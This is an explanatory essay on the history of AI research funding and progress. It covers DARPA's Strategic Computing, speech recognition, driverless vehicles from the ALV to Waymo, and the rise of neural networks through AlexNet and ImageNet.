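Lighthill's report also helped to persuade the US Defense Department to review DARPA's AI programme, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics and toward military applications, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). This hurt SRI, which had built Shakey. But funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, so the main American centres kept their researchers and students while Edinburgh shrank.

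DARPA's new programme, Strategic Computing, was meant to advance every part of the technology together. It paid for work on better ways to make chips, new computer designs, and software that could see, understand speech and reason like an expert. The planned results were an assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle management system for the Navy and a driverless vehicle for the Army. About 60 per cent of the money was for industry. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and spending on basic research rose from $44 million to $86 million.

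The two men most responsible for the plan disagreed about how it should work. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped invent the internet's basic protocols, pictured a pyramid in which progress in chips and computer design would support better AI, which would in turn support applications. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the programme to politicians and concentrated on a timeline of applications. They never really settled the disagreement, according to *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), computing professor Jonathan Bowen's review of the main history of the programme in Times Higher Education.

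A research programme can reasonably improve the foundations and wait to see what becomes possible, and an engineering programme can reasonably set a date for a product that uses existing technology. Strategic Computing set dates for products that depended on technology nobody had invented. If an application needs four new components, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four will be ready is only 24 per cent. Extra money may improve the chances for each component, but the plan can still fail if one is late. The Apollo programme had faced less of this problem because its engineers could draw mainly on established science.

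The plan also followed much of Lighthill's advice. In Agar's view, Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. DARPA tied its research to three such problems, but this did not make the missing methods easier to find. Vision software for the Army's vehicle was much harder to write than the planners had expected. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, needed huge amounts of common-sense knowledge that nobody knew how to supply.

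### Why Strategic Computing fell short

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a programme whose veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its support because a new head of the computing office reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's files, but their account is probably more trustworthy without the agency's sponsorship.

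Much of Roland and Shiman's story is about management. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, the chip designer who had worked out how to carry out the plan, all left in 1985. DARPA had seven directors during the programme, one of them temporary, and successive managers tried to give it their own direction. According to John Alic's review *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. After about 1990 a wider government programme, focused mainly on supercomputers and networks for numerical work, absorbed what was left, and support for AI did not last as long as the plan needed.

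Bad management is probably only part of the explanation. Even under a single director with a consistent plan for ten years, researchers would have had to invent methods for vision and common sense. Researchers also lacked the huge processing power that the vision work needed. The programme spent heavily on new types of computer, but these did not solve the problem. The best known was the Connection Machine, a highly parallel supercomputer. About 90 per cent of these machines went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and their manufacturer filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994. The American makers of computers designed for AI languages also collapsed, because ordinary workstations improved so quickly.

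The reviewers disagree about whether to call the programme a failure. Bowen does, and thinks failure was unsurprising given how many unknown parts had to succeed. Alic considers the label misleading, because new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field and the programme had ended only about a decade earlier. He is right that ten years was too soon to count every benefit, but the programme promised particular machines, and its contractors struggled to meet the main milestones even when they had the funding.

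Bowen also points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding, and wonders what would have happened if the billion dollars had gone to networking. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because Berners-Lee could work cheaply thanks to the existing internet, and DARPA had paid for much of the early research behind it.

### Speech recognition and the idea that had to wait

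Speech recognition is the best case for government money. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of DARPA's computing office, started a programme on continuous speech against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. He committed $3 million a year for five years and divided most of it among five main groups.

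Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had fully worked out beforehand how to test the systems. Some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA cancelled the five-year continuation that Roberts had intended. The poorly designed test therefore left speech research without major DARPA support for about eight years, at a time when the research was going fairly well. Large-scale funding resumed in 1984, when DARPA made speech part of Strategic Computing.

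The most important idea from the first programme came from two students. James and Janet Baker had become interested in speech at Rockefeller University, which had neither speech experts nor enough computing power, so they moved to Carnegie Mellon. Most groups were trying to give their programs rules of English and knowledge about the speaker and the subject, but the Bakers used a statistical method called hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a chain of unseen steps that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. A program can then calculate which sequence of words most probably produced a recording. The Bakers' system soon outperformed its rivals.

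The Bakers finished their doctorates in 1975 and went to IBM, where they wrote a program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It took roughly an hour to decode one sentence, which made it about 900 times too slow for conversation if the sentence took four seconds to say. They left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was reluctant to sell simpler products, and joined a subsidiary of Exxon that left the speech business less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which survived on custom work, simpler products and government contracts. In late 1993 they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous dictation, and in 1997 they released a program that could do it with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

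Computing power was the main limit on progress for much of this time. The Bakers had the central idea by 1975 but needed 22 years to turn it into a general dictation product. The faster computers they needed came from the ordinary desktop market, not from DARPA. DARPA's money helped to keep researchers working on speech until those computers arrived, and to improve the method in the meantime. The Bakers' persistence also mattered, since they changed employers twice and then started a company to continue the same work. But they would have found it harder to persist without the contracts DARPA began giving them in 1986.

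The claim that steady federal funding produced speech recognition is therefore only partly true. The National Research Council credits DARPA's long support for AI with creating a research field and several lasting technologies, but its own history includes the gap in funding from 1976 to 1984, when companies such as IBM continued the work. The Council also relied largely on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, who had good reason to think well of the agency that funded them. Even so, the speech recognition products on sale in 1997 are fairly strong evidence that the research had worked.

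### A shared test instead of a shared plan

DARPA organised the second speech programme differently. Its managers and the researchers agreed in advance how to measure success, and every year the competing groups tested their systems on the same tasks. The evaluations began as a way to judge DARPA's own contractors, but AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory also took part. Groups could see which methods did better and copy them.

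This arrangement reduced the damage from a wrong guess. A speech group that chose a poor method got a low score, but the other groups were unaffected. In the integrated plan, a delay in vision software could hold up a vehicle even if its computer was ready. The annual test also gave managers a reason to keep funding the research whether or not they believed in it, which would have been useful in 1976. Because the speech work continued into the late 1990s, researchers could make many small improvements instead of preparing everything for one demonstration.

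Groups that compete on the same test tend to adopt the same techniques, and critics thought that DARPA's evaluations narrowed the range of methods and discouraged basic research. The Bakers' statistical approach had come from outside the mainstream. A strict annual test in 1971 might have favored the established methods for a few years and persuaded the Bakers to work on something else. Shared tests also work only for tasks with a clear score. Counting the words a program gets wrong is much easier than measuring its common sense.

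Strategic Computing included both the speech evaluations and the military applications, so neither the agency nor the source of money explains why speech did better. Speech probably succeeded because it had a workable method, a clear measure of progress and computers that were steadily approaching the power it needed. Vision and common-sense reasoning lacked such a method, and DARPA could not create one by setting a deadline. The programme's poor organisation then made the shortage of ideas more damaging, because so many other parts of the plan depended on the same missing pieces.

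### People are slower to replace than computers

Cutting funding had a more predictable effect than increasing it. When a laboratory's lost grants are restored, it can buy a cheaper and faster computer than before, but it still lacks the researchers it would have trained in the meantime. Sutherland had already complained in 1972 that it was almost impossible to get adequate training in AI in Britain, and a department of four could do little to change that.

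The American figures show how much steady funding can do for training, though they cover all of computer science. The National Research Council reported in 1999 that federal agencies had provided roughly 70 per cent of the funding for university research in the subject since 1973. The number of new doctorates each year rose from 19 in 1966 to more than 900 in 1995. Part of that growth would surely have happened anyway, because industry wanted computer scientists. But many research managers in industry told the Council that educated students were the most valuable result of university research, and the Bakers are a good example. DARPA's first speech programme ended in 1976 with a reputation for failure, but it had already paid for the place where the Bakers, as students, learned the approach that the rest of the field later copied.

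## Driverless vehicles built with very different budgets and teams

Autonomous driving allows a closer comparison of inputs than most tasks in AI, because several groups attempted it with very different resources, some in the same years. The table gives the main figures for five efforts, with two rows for the Munich group. The speeds do not rank the efforts fairly, since an empty motorway is much easier to drive on than a desert track or a city street.

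| Effort | Money | People | Computer on board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, 1984–88 | Over $13 million for the first phase | An aerospace company and several contractors | An image processor and Intel single-board computers | 20 km/h on a test road |
| Navlab, from 1986 | Under $1.2 million proposed for two vans, one built | Researchers at one university | Workstations and an experimental parallel computer | About 32 km/h at most |
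| Munich van, 1987 | University funds and research grants | A small university group | About a dozen Intel microprocessors | 96 km/h on an empty motorway |
| Munich car, 1994–95 | A share of Prometheus's €749 million | Twenty funded researchers | Up to 60 small processors, later about a fifth as many | Over 1,600 km of autonomous driving on one trip |
| Stanford's Stanley, 2005 | Sponsors' money, probably under $1 million | About thirty | Six Pentium M computers | 212 km of desert in just under seven hours |
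| Waymo, to February 2026 | About $27 billion in four funding rounds | About 2,600 in early 2023 | Purpose-built computers | Over 400,000 rides a week |

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was the Army's part of Strategic Computing. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract in August 1984. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software, and other groups worked on parts for later versions. DARPA's spending on computer vision rose from $2–3 million a year to $8–9 million, according to the Good Science Project, a research-policy organisation.

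The ALV was badly short of computing power. Roland and Shiman report DARPA's estimate that the ALV's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the computers of 1983 managed 30 to 40 million. The parallel machines meant to close the gap were not ready, so Martin bought commercially available equipment. In May 1985 the ALV followed 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. By November 1987 it could reach 20 km/h and steer around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h.

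Besides having slow computers, the ALV lost the edge of the road when the light changed or trucks tracked dirt onto the tarmac. Maryland wrote four road-following programs in succession. One worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly for the vehicle's computers. A faster machine would have helped with the fourth program, but researchers still had to find a method that worked in more than one kind of place.

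The ALV's managers made it harder to experiment. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project at DARPA, asked vision researchers what they could realistically achieve and then, by his own account, added about 20 per cent. DARPA also added public demonstrations. Martin's engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one of them, and had little time to try other people's experimental software. Another contractor, Advanced Decision Systems, wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the company could not even test it in a car park. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project stifled the technology it was meant to advance and used money that might have been better spent on research.

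Even so, in the summer of 1987 the ALV became the first autonomous vehicle to drive across open country on a route it had chosen itself, avoiding gullies and bushes. But the Army had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

### Navlab

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had doubted from the start that Martin would have time for experiments. He also had a "hankering" to see what a university could do with much less money. In 1985 Carnegie Mellon offered to convert two Chevrolet vans for less than $1.2 million and to supply further copies for $265,000 each. Budget cuts left the university with one van, called Navlab.

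Navlab was a van that carried its own power supply, computers and sensors, and graduate students rode inside with the equipment. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres per second, far slower than the ALV. Its researchers could accept this speed because the press had not been invited to watch. They could try a risky program, watch it fail from inside the van and change it the same day.

Carnegie Mellon was also supposed to combine software from about a dozen other groups. Its researchers made a sincere effort, but the programs were hard to connect and often worked badly outdoors because they had been designed in laboratories. The researchers eventually wrote the software they needed themselves. The other groups contributed less than the programme's size suggested because combining their work took so much effort.

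The university kept building vehicles after the ALV ended. Navlab II reached 62 miles per hour on the highway with the help of neural networks, a technique Strategic Computing had discounted. Navlab III was a faculty member's Honda Accord controlled by a notebook computer. In 1995 Navlab 5 steered itself for about 98 per cent of a journey of more than 5,000 km across the United States, while a person worked the accelerator and brakes. The comparison with the ALV favours Navlab, the smaller project, but Navlab also benefited from DARPA's wider spending on vision and parallel computers, which is not included in its own cost.

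### Dickmanns's method in Munich

Ernst Dickmanns came to driverless cars from aerospace engineering. When he moved to the new university of the German armed forces in Munich in 1975, he expected microprocessors to become ten times as fast every four or five years. A German doctorate took about that long, so each generation of students could expect roughly ten times the computing power of the last, and the market would pay for the improvement. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2015) describes this plan, which did not require anyone to invent a new type of computer.

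Ernst Dickmanns started with very little. His first outside grant paid for two researchers, according to his group's website, Dyna-Vision. In 1984, after students had tested the idea in a simulator, he bought a five-ton van with his institute's own funds.

Dickmanns's program predicted where the lane markings should appear in the next picture and looked for edges only in those places. It based each prediction on its estimates of the van's position, speed and direction, and of the curve of the road. If a marking appeared slightly to the left of the prediction, the program corrected these estimates and predicted the next picture, repeating the process about twelve times a second. Most vision programs of the time analysed each picture from scratch, which could take minutes. They then compared successive pictures to work out how the vehicle had moved, which magnified any errors.

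This is a form of Kalman filtering, which control engineers already used to track moving objects from imperfect measurements. Dickmanns called his version the 4-D approach, for three dimensions of space plus time. It reduced the computing needed because the first system read at most six windows of 32 by 32 points, about a tenth of a 240 by 240 picture. The system also didn't need to store old pictures, because the estimates already contained the information drawn from them.

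The loop had to run fast because the approximations in the mathematics hold only when little changes between pictures. At 108 km/h and ten pictures a second, a car moves three metres between pictures. The same piece of road therefore appears in about eight pictures as the car approaches, so the program can correct a mistake made in any one of them.

In 1987 the van drove itself at its top speed of 96 km/h on a stretch of Autobahn that had not yet opened. Its dozen or so chips probably managed no more than 10 million instructions per second in total, the level given for early self-driving vans on Moravec's ladder. A better method had allowed it to drive with a thousandth of the computing power at the lower end of DARPA's estimate for the ALV.

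It could do so partly because Dickmanns had chosen an easy road. The road had no traffic, and German engineers build motorway curves to a standard formula, so two numbers were enough to describe the bend ahead. Carnegie Mellon was testing on park paths, where its software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads. Dickmanns claimed that his van performed about ten times as well as any other vision-guided vehicle. That is fair for speed, but it is little evidence of how the van would have done in the park. Even so, he showed good research taste in choosing a useful problem that was simple enough to solve.

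### What Prometheus added

Prometheus was a European research programme on road traffic that ran from 1987 to 1994. Its funding was €749 million, according to the University of Portsmouth's *European Eureka Project*, and only part of that went to driverless cars. Not all of the funding was public. In the second phase, Italy planned to cover about 34 per cent of its participants' eligible costs, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

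Carmakers had planned to guide cars with electric cables buried in the road, but the van's results in 1987 helped persuade them to use cameras instead. After another successful demonstration in 1991, Daimler-Benz asked for a passenger car that could carry guests. Dickmanns (2024) recalls in *Evolution of the “4-D Approach” to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles* that his group agreed on condition that the project paid for twenty researchers, and was surprised when it did.

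The extra people and computing made a clear difference. In 1994 two Mercedes saloons drove more than 1,000 km in ordinary traffic on three-lane motorways near Paris, at up to 130 km/h. They followed other vehicles and changed lanes once the safety driver had agreed. They ran on up to 60 transputers, European microprocessors designed to work in networks. Some of the students' programs, including one for recognising people, were still too slow to use. The idea that had let the group manage with a dozen chips in 1987 also allowed the researchers to attempt harder problems, which needed more computing.

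In November 1995, one of the cars drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back, using newer processors ten times as powerful. Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* records more than 400 automatic lane changes, a top speed of 180 km/h and a longest uninterrupted stretch of about 160 km. At the highest speeds, the safety driver had to watch for distant obstacles because the cameras could not see far enough.

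The car drove itself for about 95 per cent of the distance it attempted, but it needed a reset about every 9 km on average. It carried out more than half of these resets by itself. It failed repeatedly at roadworks, because German road crews paint temporary lane markings in yellow and leave the white ones in place, and the car's black-and-white cameras could not tell them apart. Restarting the system did not help, because both sets of lines were still there.

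Dickmanns and Daimler ended their partnership in 1996. By Dickmanns's account, Daimler wanted simple systems with fixed cameras to assist a human driver, while he wanted cameras that could turn and focus like eyes and a vehicle that could also drive on minor roads. Daimler's choice made commercial sense because the vision equipment in the 1994 cars cost more than the cars, and a system that can handle 95 per cent of a journey can be a good assistant if a person is watching the road.

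### From no finishers to five

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004, offering a prize instead of a contract. Teams had to find their own money, and the first vehicle to complete a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert would win $1 million. None finished. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon, went the farthest, covering 7.4 miles before it got stuck on a mountain bend.

In October 2005, nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won the prize, which DARPA had doubled to $2 million. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than Sandstorm had in 2004.

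Stanley's software dealt with a problem that had troubled the ALV. Its laser scanners measured the height of the ground as the car moved, but bouncing made the car's tilt hard to estimate. An error of half a degree changes the apparent height of ground 20 metres away by about 17 centimetres, so a flat road could appear to have a kerb across it. The team modelled how such errors grow between two measurements, then tuned the model on examples from a human driver, counting ground the wheels had crossed as safe and strips to either side as obstacles. In the team's test, this cut the share of safe ground wrongly marked as an obstacle from about 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent.

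The lasers reached only about 25 metres ahead, which was too short for high speeds. The software therefore took the ground that the lasers had just found to be safe, learned its colours from the camera picture and looked for similar colours farther away. It kept relearning them as the car moved. Changes in light or dirt colour were less of a problem than they had been for the ALV, because nobody had to decide beforehand what a road looked like. The software also used a method related to Dickmanns's Kalman filter to estimate the car's position from satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel measurements.

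This learning probably helped Stanley win, but it does not explain why so many vehicles finished. Sandstorm, whose software relied more on detailed route planning, finished only eleven minutes behind Stanley. The same team's newer vehicle, H1ghlander, led until its engine lost power. A team from a Louisiana insurance company with no background in robotics finished fourth.

Computing power changed too little to be the main cause of the improvement. Even if it doubled every year, it would have increased about threefold in nineteen months, while the best distance increased eighteenfold. The main types of sensor were already available in 2004. The larger prize attracted 195 applications, up from 106, but several of the best vehicles came from teams that had entered the first race.

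Those teams had mostly gained experience and time to test. In 2004 many had built their vehicles in about a year and had little chance to find out how they would fail. Sandstorm is the best evidence, because largely the same vehicle covered 7.4 miles in 2004 and the full course in 2005, after another year and a half of work. The distances exaggerate the improvement, however, because the 2004 course had its sharp mountain bends near the start, while the most dangerous pass in 2005 was near the finish. A vehicle that failed on such a pass would have covered many more miles in the second race, though five vehicles got through.

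The teams' experience also went back much further than 2004. William Whittaker, whose laboratory had built Navlab, led the Carnegie Mellon team. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, and Michael Montemerlo, who wrote much of Stanley's software, had both worked at Carnegie Mellon until 2003. DARPA could get results from a small prize partly because it had spent two decades funding the field where these people trained.

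### From Google's test cars to Waymo

Google began its driverless car project in 2009 and hired several leaders of the desert teams, including Thrun, Montemerlo and Carnegie Mellon's Chris Urmson. One of its first goals was to drive ten difficult California routes, each about 100 miles long, without human intervention. Roughly fifteen engineers achieved this in under two years.

Google's driverless car project took another ten years to offer the general public rides with nobody at the wheel, starting in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Google had spent about $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, well before it had anything to sell, according to a figure that came out in a lawsuit against Uber. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

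In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. That was several hundred times the cost of the ALV's first phase, even after adjusting for inflation. The company said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and had completed over 20 million in total. The size of its staff is less clear, but in early 2023 it cut 209 jobs, which it described as 8 per cent of its workforce, so it must have had about 2,600 employees before the cuts.

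### Why the service cost so much more

Google once considered a cheaper product that kept a human driver as backup. Around 2012 it let employees use its cars on their motorway commutes, provided they kept watching the road. Cameras inside the cars showed that the employees soon stopped paying attention, and one fell asleep. Google dropped the idea and decided to remove the driver's responsibility altogether. Its cars then had to handle the last few per cent of situations, which Daimler had planned to leave to a person.

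Those situations are numerous and individually rare. A demonstration can avoid most of them, because its organisers choose the route and can postpone the run if it rains. The ALV only needed to handle one test road on a suitable day, whereas a taxi has to deal with whatever happens on any street it serves. Engineers often learn what the software can't handle only after a great deal of driving. In late 2025, after its cars had travelled well over 100 million miles without a driver, Waymo recalled its software because they had illegally passed stopped school buses.

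It also takes far more driving to show that a car is safe than to show that it works. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. Driverless cars that averaged exactly one death per 100 million miles would still have about a 5 per cent chance of going 300 million miles without one, so a company would need roughly that many miles without a death to be 95 per cent sure that its cars do better. The drive to Odense and back was about 1,100 miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they can be compared after fewer miles, and Waymo calculates that its cars have about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, but it covers 127 million miles, which no university group could have paid for.

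Some of Waymo's staff do work that would never appear in a research budget, such as charging, cleaning and repairing cars, or responding when a car needs guidance. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could handle junctions without working lights, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. The fleet sent so many requests at once that replies were delayed and cars stood still in the road, whereas a single test car would have received its answer immediately.

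Research and deployment therefore seem to be limited by different things. Dickmanns's group was limited at first by the lack of a method that could run on cheap chips, and the desert teams by the time they had to test. In both cases a few dozen capable people were enough. A dependable service needs money above all, because it has to pay for thousands of people and a fleet of cars for years before the fares come in. Besides testing, Google's engineers spent those years teaching the cars to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers and to predict what they would do next, which neither the desert races nor the Autobahn had required. Much of that ability came from neural networks, which improved greatly during the same decade.

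## Neural networks and Cyc, two long efforts by determined people

In 1972 Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate at Edinburgh under Christopher Longuet-Higgins. Hinton wanted to work on neural networks, but Longuet-Higgins had lost faith in them and urged him to change subject. Hinton refused. Forty years later he and two of his own students used a neural network to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon adopted the approach. People who think that stubborn individuals set the pace of AI usually have this story in mind.

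Douglas Lenat was as stubborn as the neural network researchers. In 1984 he began Cyc, an attempt to write down human common sense by hand, and he continued until his death in 2023 without getting the result he wanted. He had more money than they did for much of that time.

### Who paid while neural networks were unpopular

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result. The program learns these weights from examples, so the programmer does not write rules for the task. The usual method is backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. The program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes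 every weight slightly to reduce that error.

Neural networks went out of favour after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not do. They lost ground again in the 1990s, when other statistical methods did about as well on the small data sets then available, were easier to use and had better theory behind them. Networks with many layers were also slow and hard to train.

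Yann LeCun had good reason to carry on, because his networks worked. He joined AT&T's Bell Labs in 1988 and developed convolutional networks, which slide a small pattern detector across a picture. A detector that has learned to find an edge in one corner can then find it anywhere, and the network needs far fewer weights. By the late 1990s, machines using these networks were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. But AT&T split up in 1996, which separated LeCun's researchers from the people selling the product, and he eventually moved to New York University. Yoshua Bengio, who had worked with him at Bell Labs, had joined the University of Montreal in 1993.

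Hinton's support came partly from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which quotes him as saying that he came to Canada in 1987 partly because it had offered him a fellowship. He also disliked that American AI research depended on military money. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, adds that Canada's science research council helped pay for his work at the University of Toronto.

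In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years, and LeCun was an early member. CIFAR funds its programmes for five years at a time and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. *AI in Canada*, a web history, puts the neural computation programme's budget at roughly a million Canadian dollars a year. That figure is poorly sourced but plausible, since CIFAR spent about C$21 million a year on all its core activities, according to a later evaluation by the Government of Canada (2022).

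A million dollars a year is very little for a group of this quality, and it was enough only because universities were already paying the members' salaries. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio found it harder to publish and attract students while their subject was unpopular. They persisted, but they also had funding, and none of them had to give up research to earn a living.

The programme's effect is harder to judge. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time. This drew new people into the field, but the network that won in 2012 did not use it. CIFAR probably contributed most by bringing people together, including the 28 students who attended its first summer school in 2005. However, most of the claims for its importance come from CIFAR itself, and nobody knows how many of those people would have worked on neural networks anyway.

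### AlexNet as an experiment

In the 2012 ImageNet challenge, each entry had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle, after learning from about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and an error meant that none was right. The best entry's error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 the winner's error rate was 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up, a group from the University of Tokyo that used hand-designed features, had a rate of 26.2 per cent.

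Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, created the winning program, later called AlexNet. They described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, so its basic design was more than twenty years old. But it had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known digit reader of 1998. Krizhevsky trained it in a bedroom at his parents' house on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for computer games and sold for around $500 each. One training run took five to six days.

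The paper is unusually useful for a question about inputs because it reports what many of the ingredients contributed separately.

| Ingredient | What it did | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler response curve for each unit | Kept learning from slowing down when a unit's output was large | A small test network learned six times as fast |
| Second graphics card | Provided memory for a larger network | 1.2 points fewer errors than a network with half as many detectors |
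| Scaling each unit's output by its neighbours' | Made units compete | 1.2 points fewer errors |
| Overlapping regions when summarising a layer | Lost less detail | 0.3 points fewer errors |
| Shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of pictures | Stopped the network from memorising the examples | Allowed a much larger network |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Stopped units from relying on each other too much | Prevented severe memorising, but doubled the training needed |
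| Averaging five networks | Cancelled out some of their individual mistakes | Errors fell from 18.2 to 16.4 per cent |
| Two more networks, first trained on extra ImageNet pictures | Provided more examples | Errors fell from 16.4 to 15.3 per cent |

A single network trained without the extra pictures beat the runner-up by eight points. The refinements with a measured effect on errors account for perhaps three points, so most of the lead must have come from training a large convolutional network on many pictures. Nobody could have done that in 1998, because the data did not exist and the computing would have taken far too long. Dropout and the altered pictures also mattered a great deal, since a network of this size would have memorized its training examples without them.

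Graphics processors (GPUs) suited the task because drawing a frame of a game and running a neural network both involve doing the same arithmetic for many points at once. A Swiss group had measured speeds 10 to 60 times those of an ordinary processor for this type of network. At that rate, AlexNet's six days of training would have taken between two months and a year on an ordinary processor. Krizhevsky could try a change and see the result within a week, which Moravec could not do with the Cart. The paper predicted that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

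The three authors also contributed different things. Hinton had persisted for forty years and kept a laboratory going where students like Sutskever and Krizhevsky could meet. Sutskever was convinced that a big enough network would win. Krizhevsky wrote the program, using his rare ability to write very fast code for graphics cards. Hinton has joked that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work and he himself got the Nobel Prize, but the joke understates his own contribution.

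### The inputs that others paid for

The Toronto group that built AlexNet spent perhaps a thousand dollars on graphics cards, but it relied on technology it could not have afforded to develop. People who bought computer games had paid for the development of those cards over more than a decade. Nvidia had also spent heavily on CUDA, a system released in 2007 that let programmers use its cards for general calculation.

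Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures, in 2007 because she thought researchers were putting too much effort into algorithms and too little into data. Colleagues advised her to do something more useful for her career, and she failed to win federal grants for the project. She first hired undergraduates at about $10 an hour to find and label pictures, then worked out that they would need about 90 years to finish. A student told her about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. By Li's count, almost 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped between 2007 and 2010. The finished collection had about 15 million pictures in 22,000 categories.

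The parallelisation penalty is small for labelling photographs, because one worker can decide whether a picture shows a husky without knowing what the others decided. Li's team could check doubtful cases by asking several people. A large number of strangers could therefore do work that would have taken a small team decades.

Li persisted too. Besides the images, she provided an annual challenge that tested and scored all entries in the same way, much as DARPA's speech evaluations had done. Sceptics of neural networks could compare the winning network's error rate of 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2% without having to accept Hinton's view of the brain.

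### Cireșan was there first

The Swiss group that had measured the speed of graphics cards also used them to win contests. Its members, including Dan Cireșan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber, worked at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano. In 2010 they trained a plain neural network on a graphics card and set a record for reading handwritten digits. They switched to convolutional networks, and in August 2011 they won a German contest on recognising traffic signs with an error rate of 0.54 per cent. The rate was 1.16 per cent for people who took the same test and 1.69 per cent for a program from LeCun's group. Before the ImageNet result in the autumn of 2012, the group also won contests on Chinese handwriting and on tracing the membranes of nerve cells in microscope images.

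So the central combination of a deep convolutional network and a graphics card was winning contests more than a year before AlexNet, in another country and without CIFAR's programme. AlexNet's paper cites the Lugano work. The two achievements differed somewhat, though. The traffic-sign contest had 43 categories and about 39,000 training pictures. AlexNet learned from about thirty times as many pictures, each with around twenty times as many pixels, and it needed ways to stop such a large network from memorising them. Many researchers who could explain away success with road signs found success with ordinary photographs much more convincing.

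Google was also approaching the same result with far more equipment. In June 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford described a very large network that had learned from YouTube images for three days on 16,000 processor cores. The network clearly improved on earlier results for the full set of ImageNet categories. AlexNet used two graphics cards, which suggests that Krizhevsky's programming saved a lot of money, but not that the field would have waited long without him.

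If AlexNet had never existed, somebody would probably have won the ImageNet challenge with a similar network within a year or two. The data was public, the contest was annual and graphics cards were getting faster. Almost all the leading entries in 2013 were neural networks, but that is weak evidence of this, because their builders had seen AlexNet win.

The earlier work is a harder test. Several people discovered backpropagation independently, including Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974. By 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan had built a network with much the same layout as LeCun's, though he trained it differently. Schmidhuber, like Hinton, had worked on neural networks through the years when they were unpopular. No one of these people looks indispensable, but the group might have been, because it was so small. If Hinton had given up in 1995, the others could have continued,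 but if they had all given up, hardly anybody would have been ready to use cheap graphics cards and a million labelled photographs when they became available. Clancy's point about unfashionable ideas applies better here to a small community than to any one member.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

Lenat was talented. In 1981 he entered a tournament for a complicated war game with a fleet designed by his program Eurisko, and won. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again the next year. But Eurisko also produced ridiculous ideas, and Lenat had to steer it away from them every morning, according to his Dignity Memorial obituary, *Douglas Lenat*. He concluded that a machine could not make real discoveries by itself until it had common sense.

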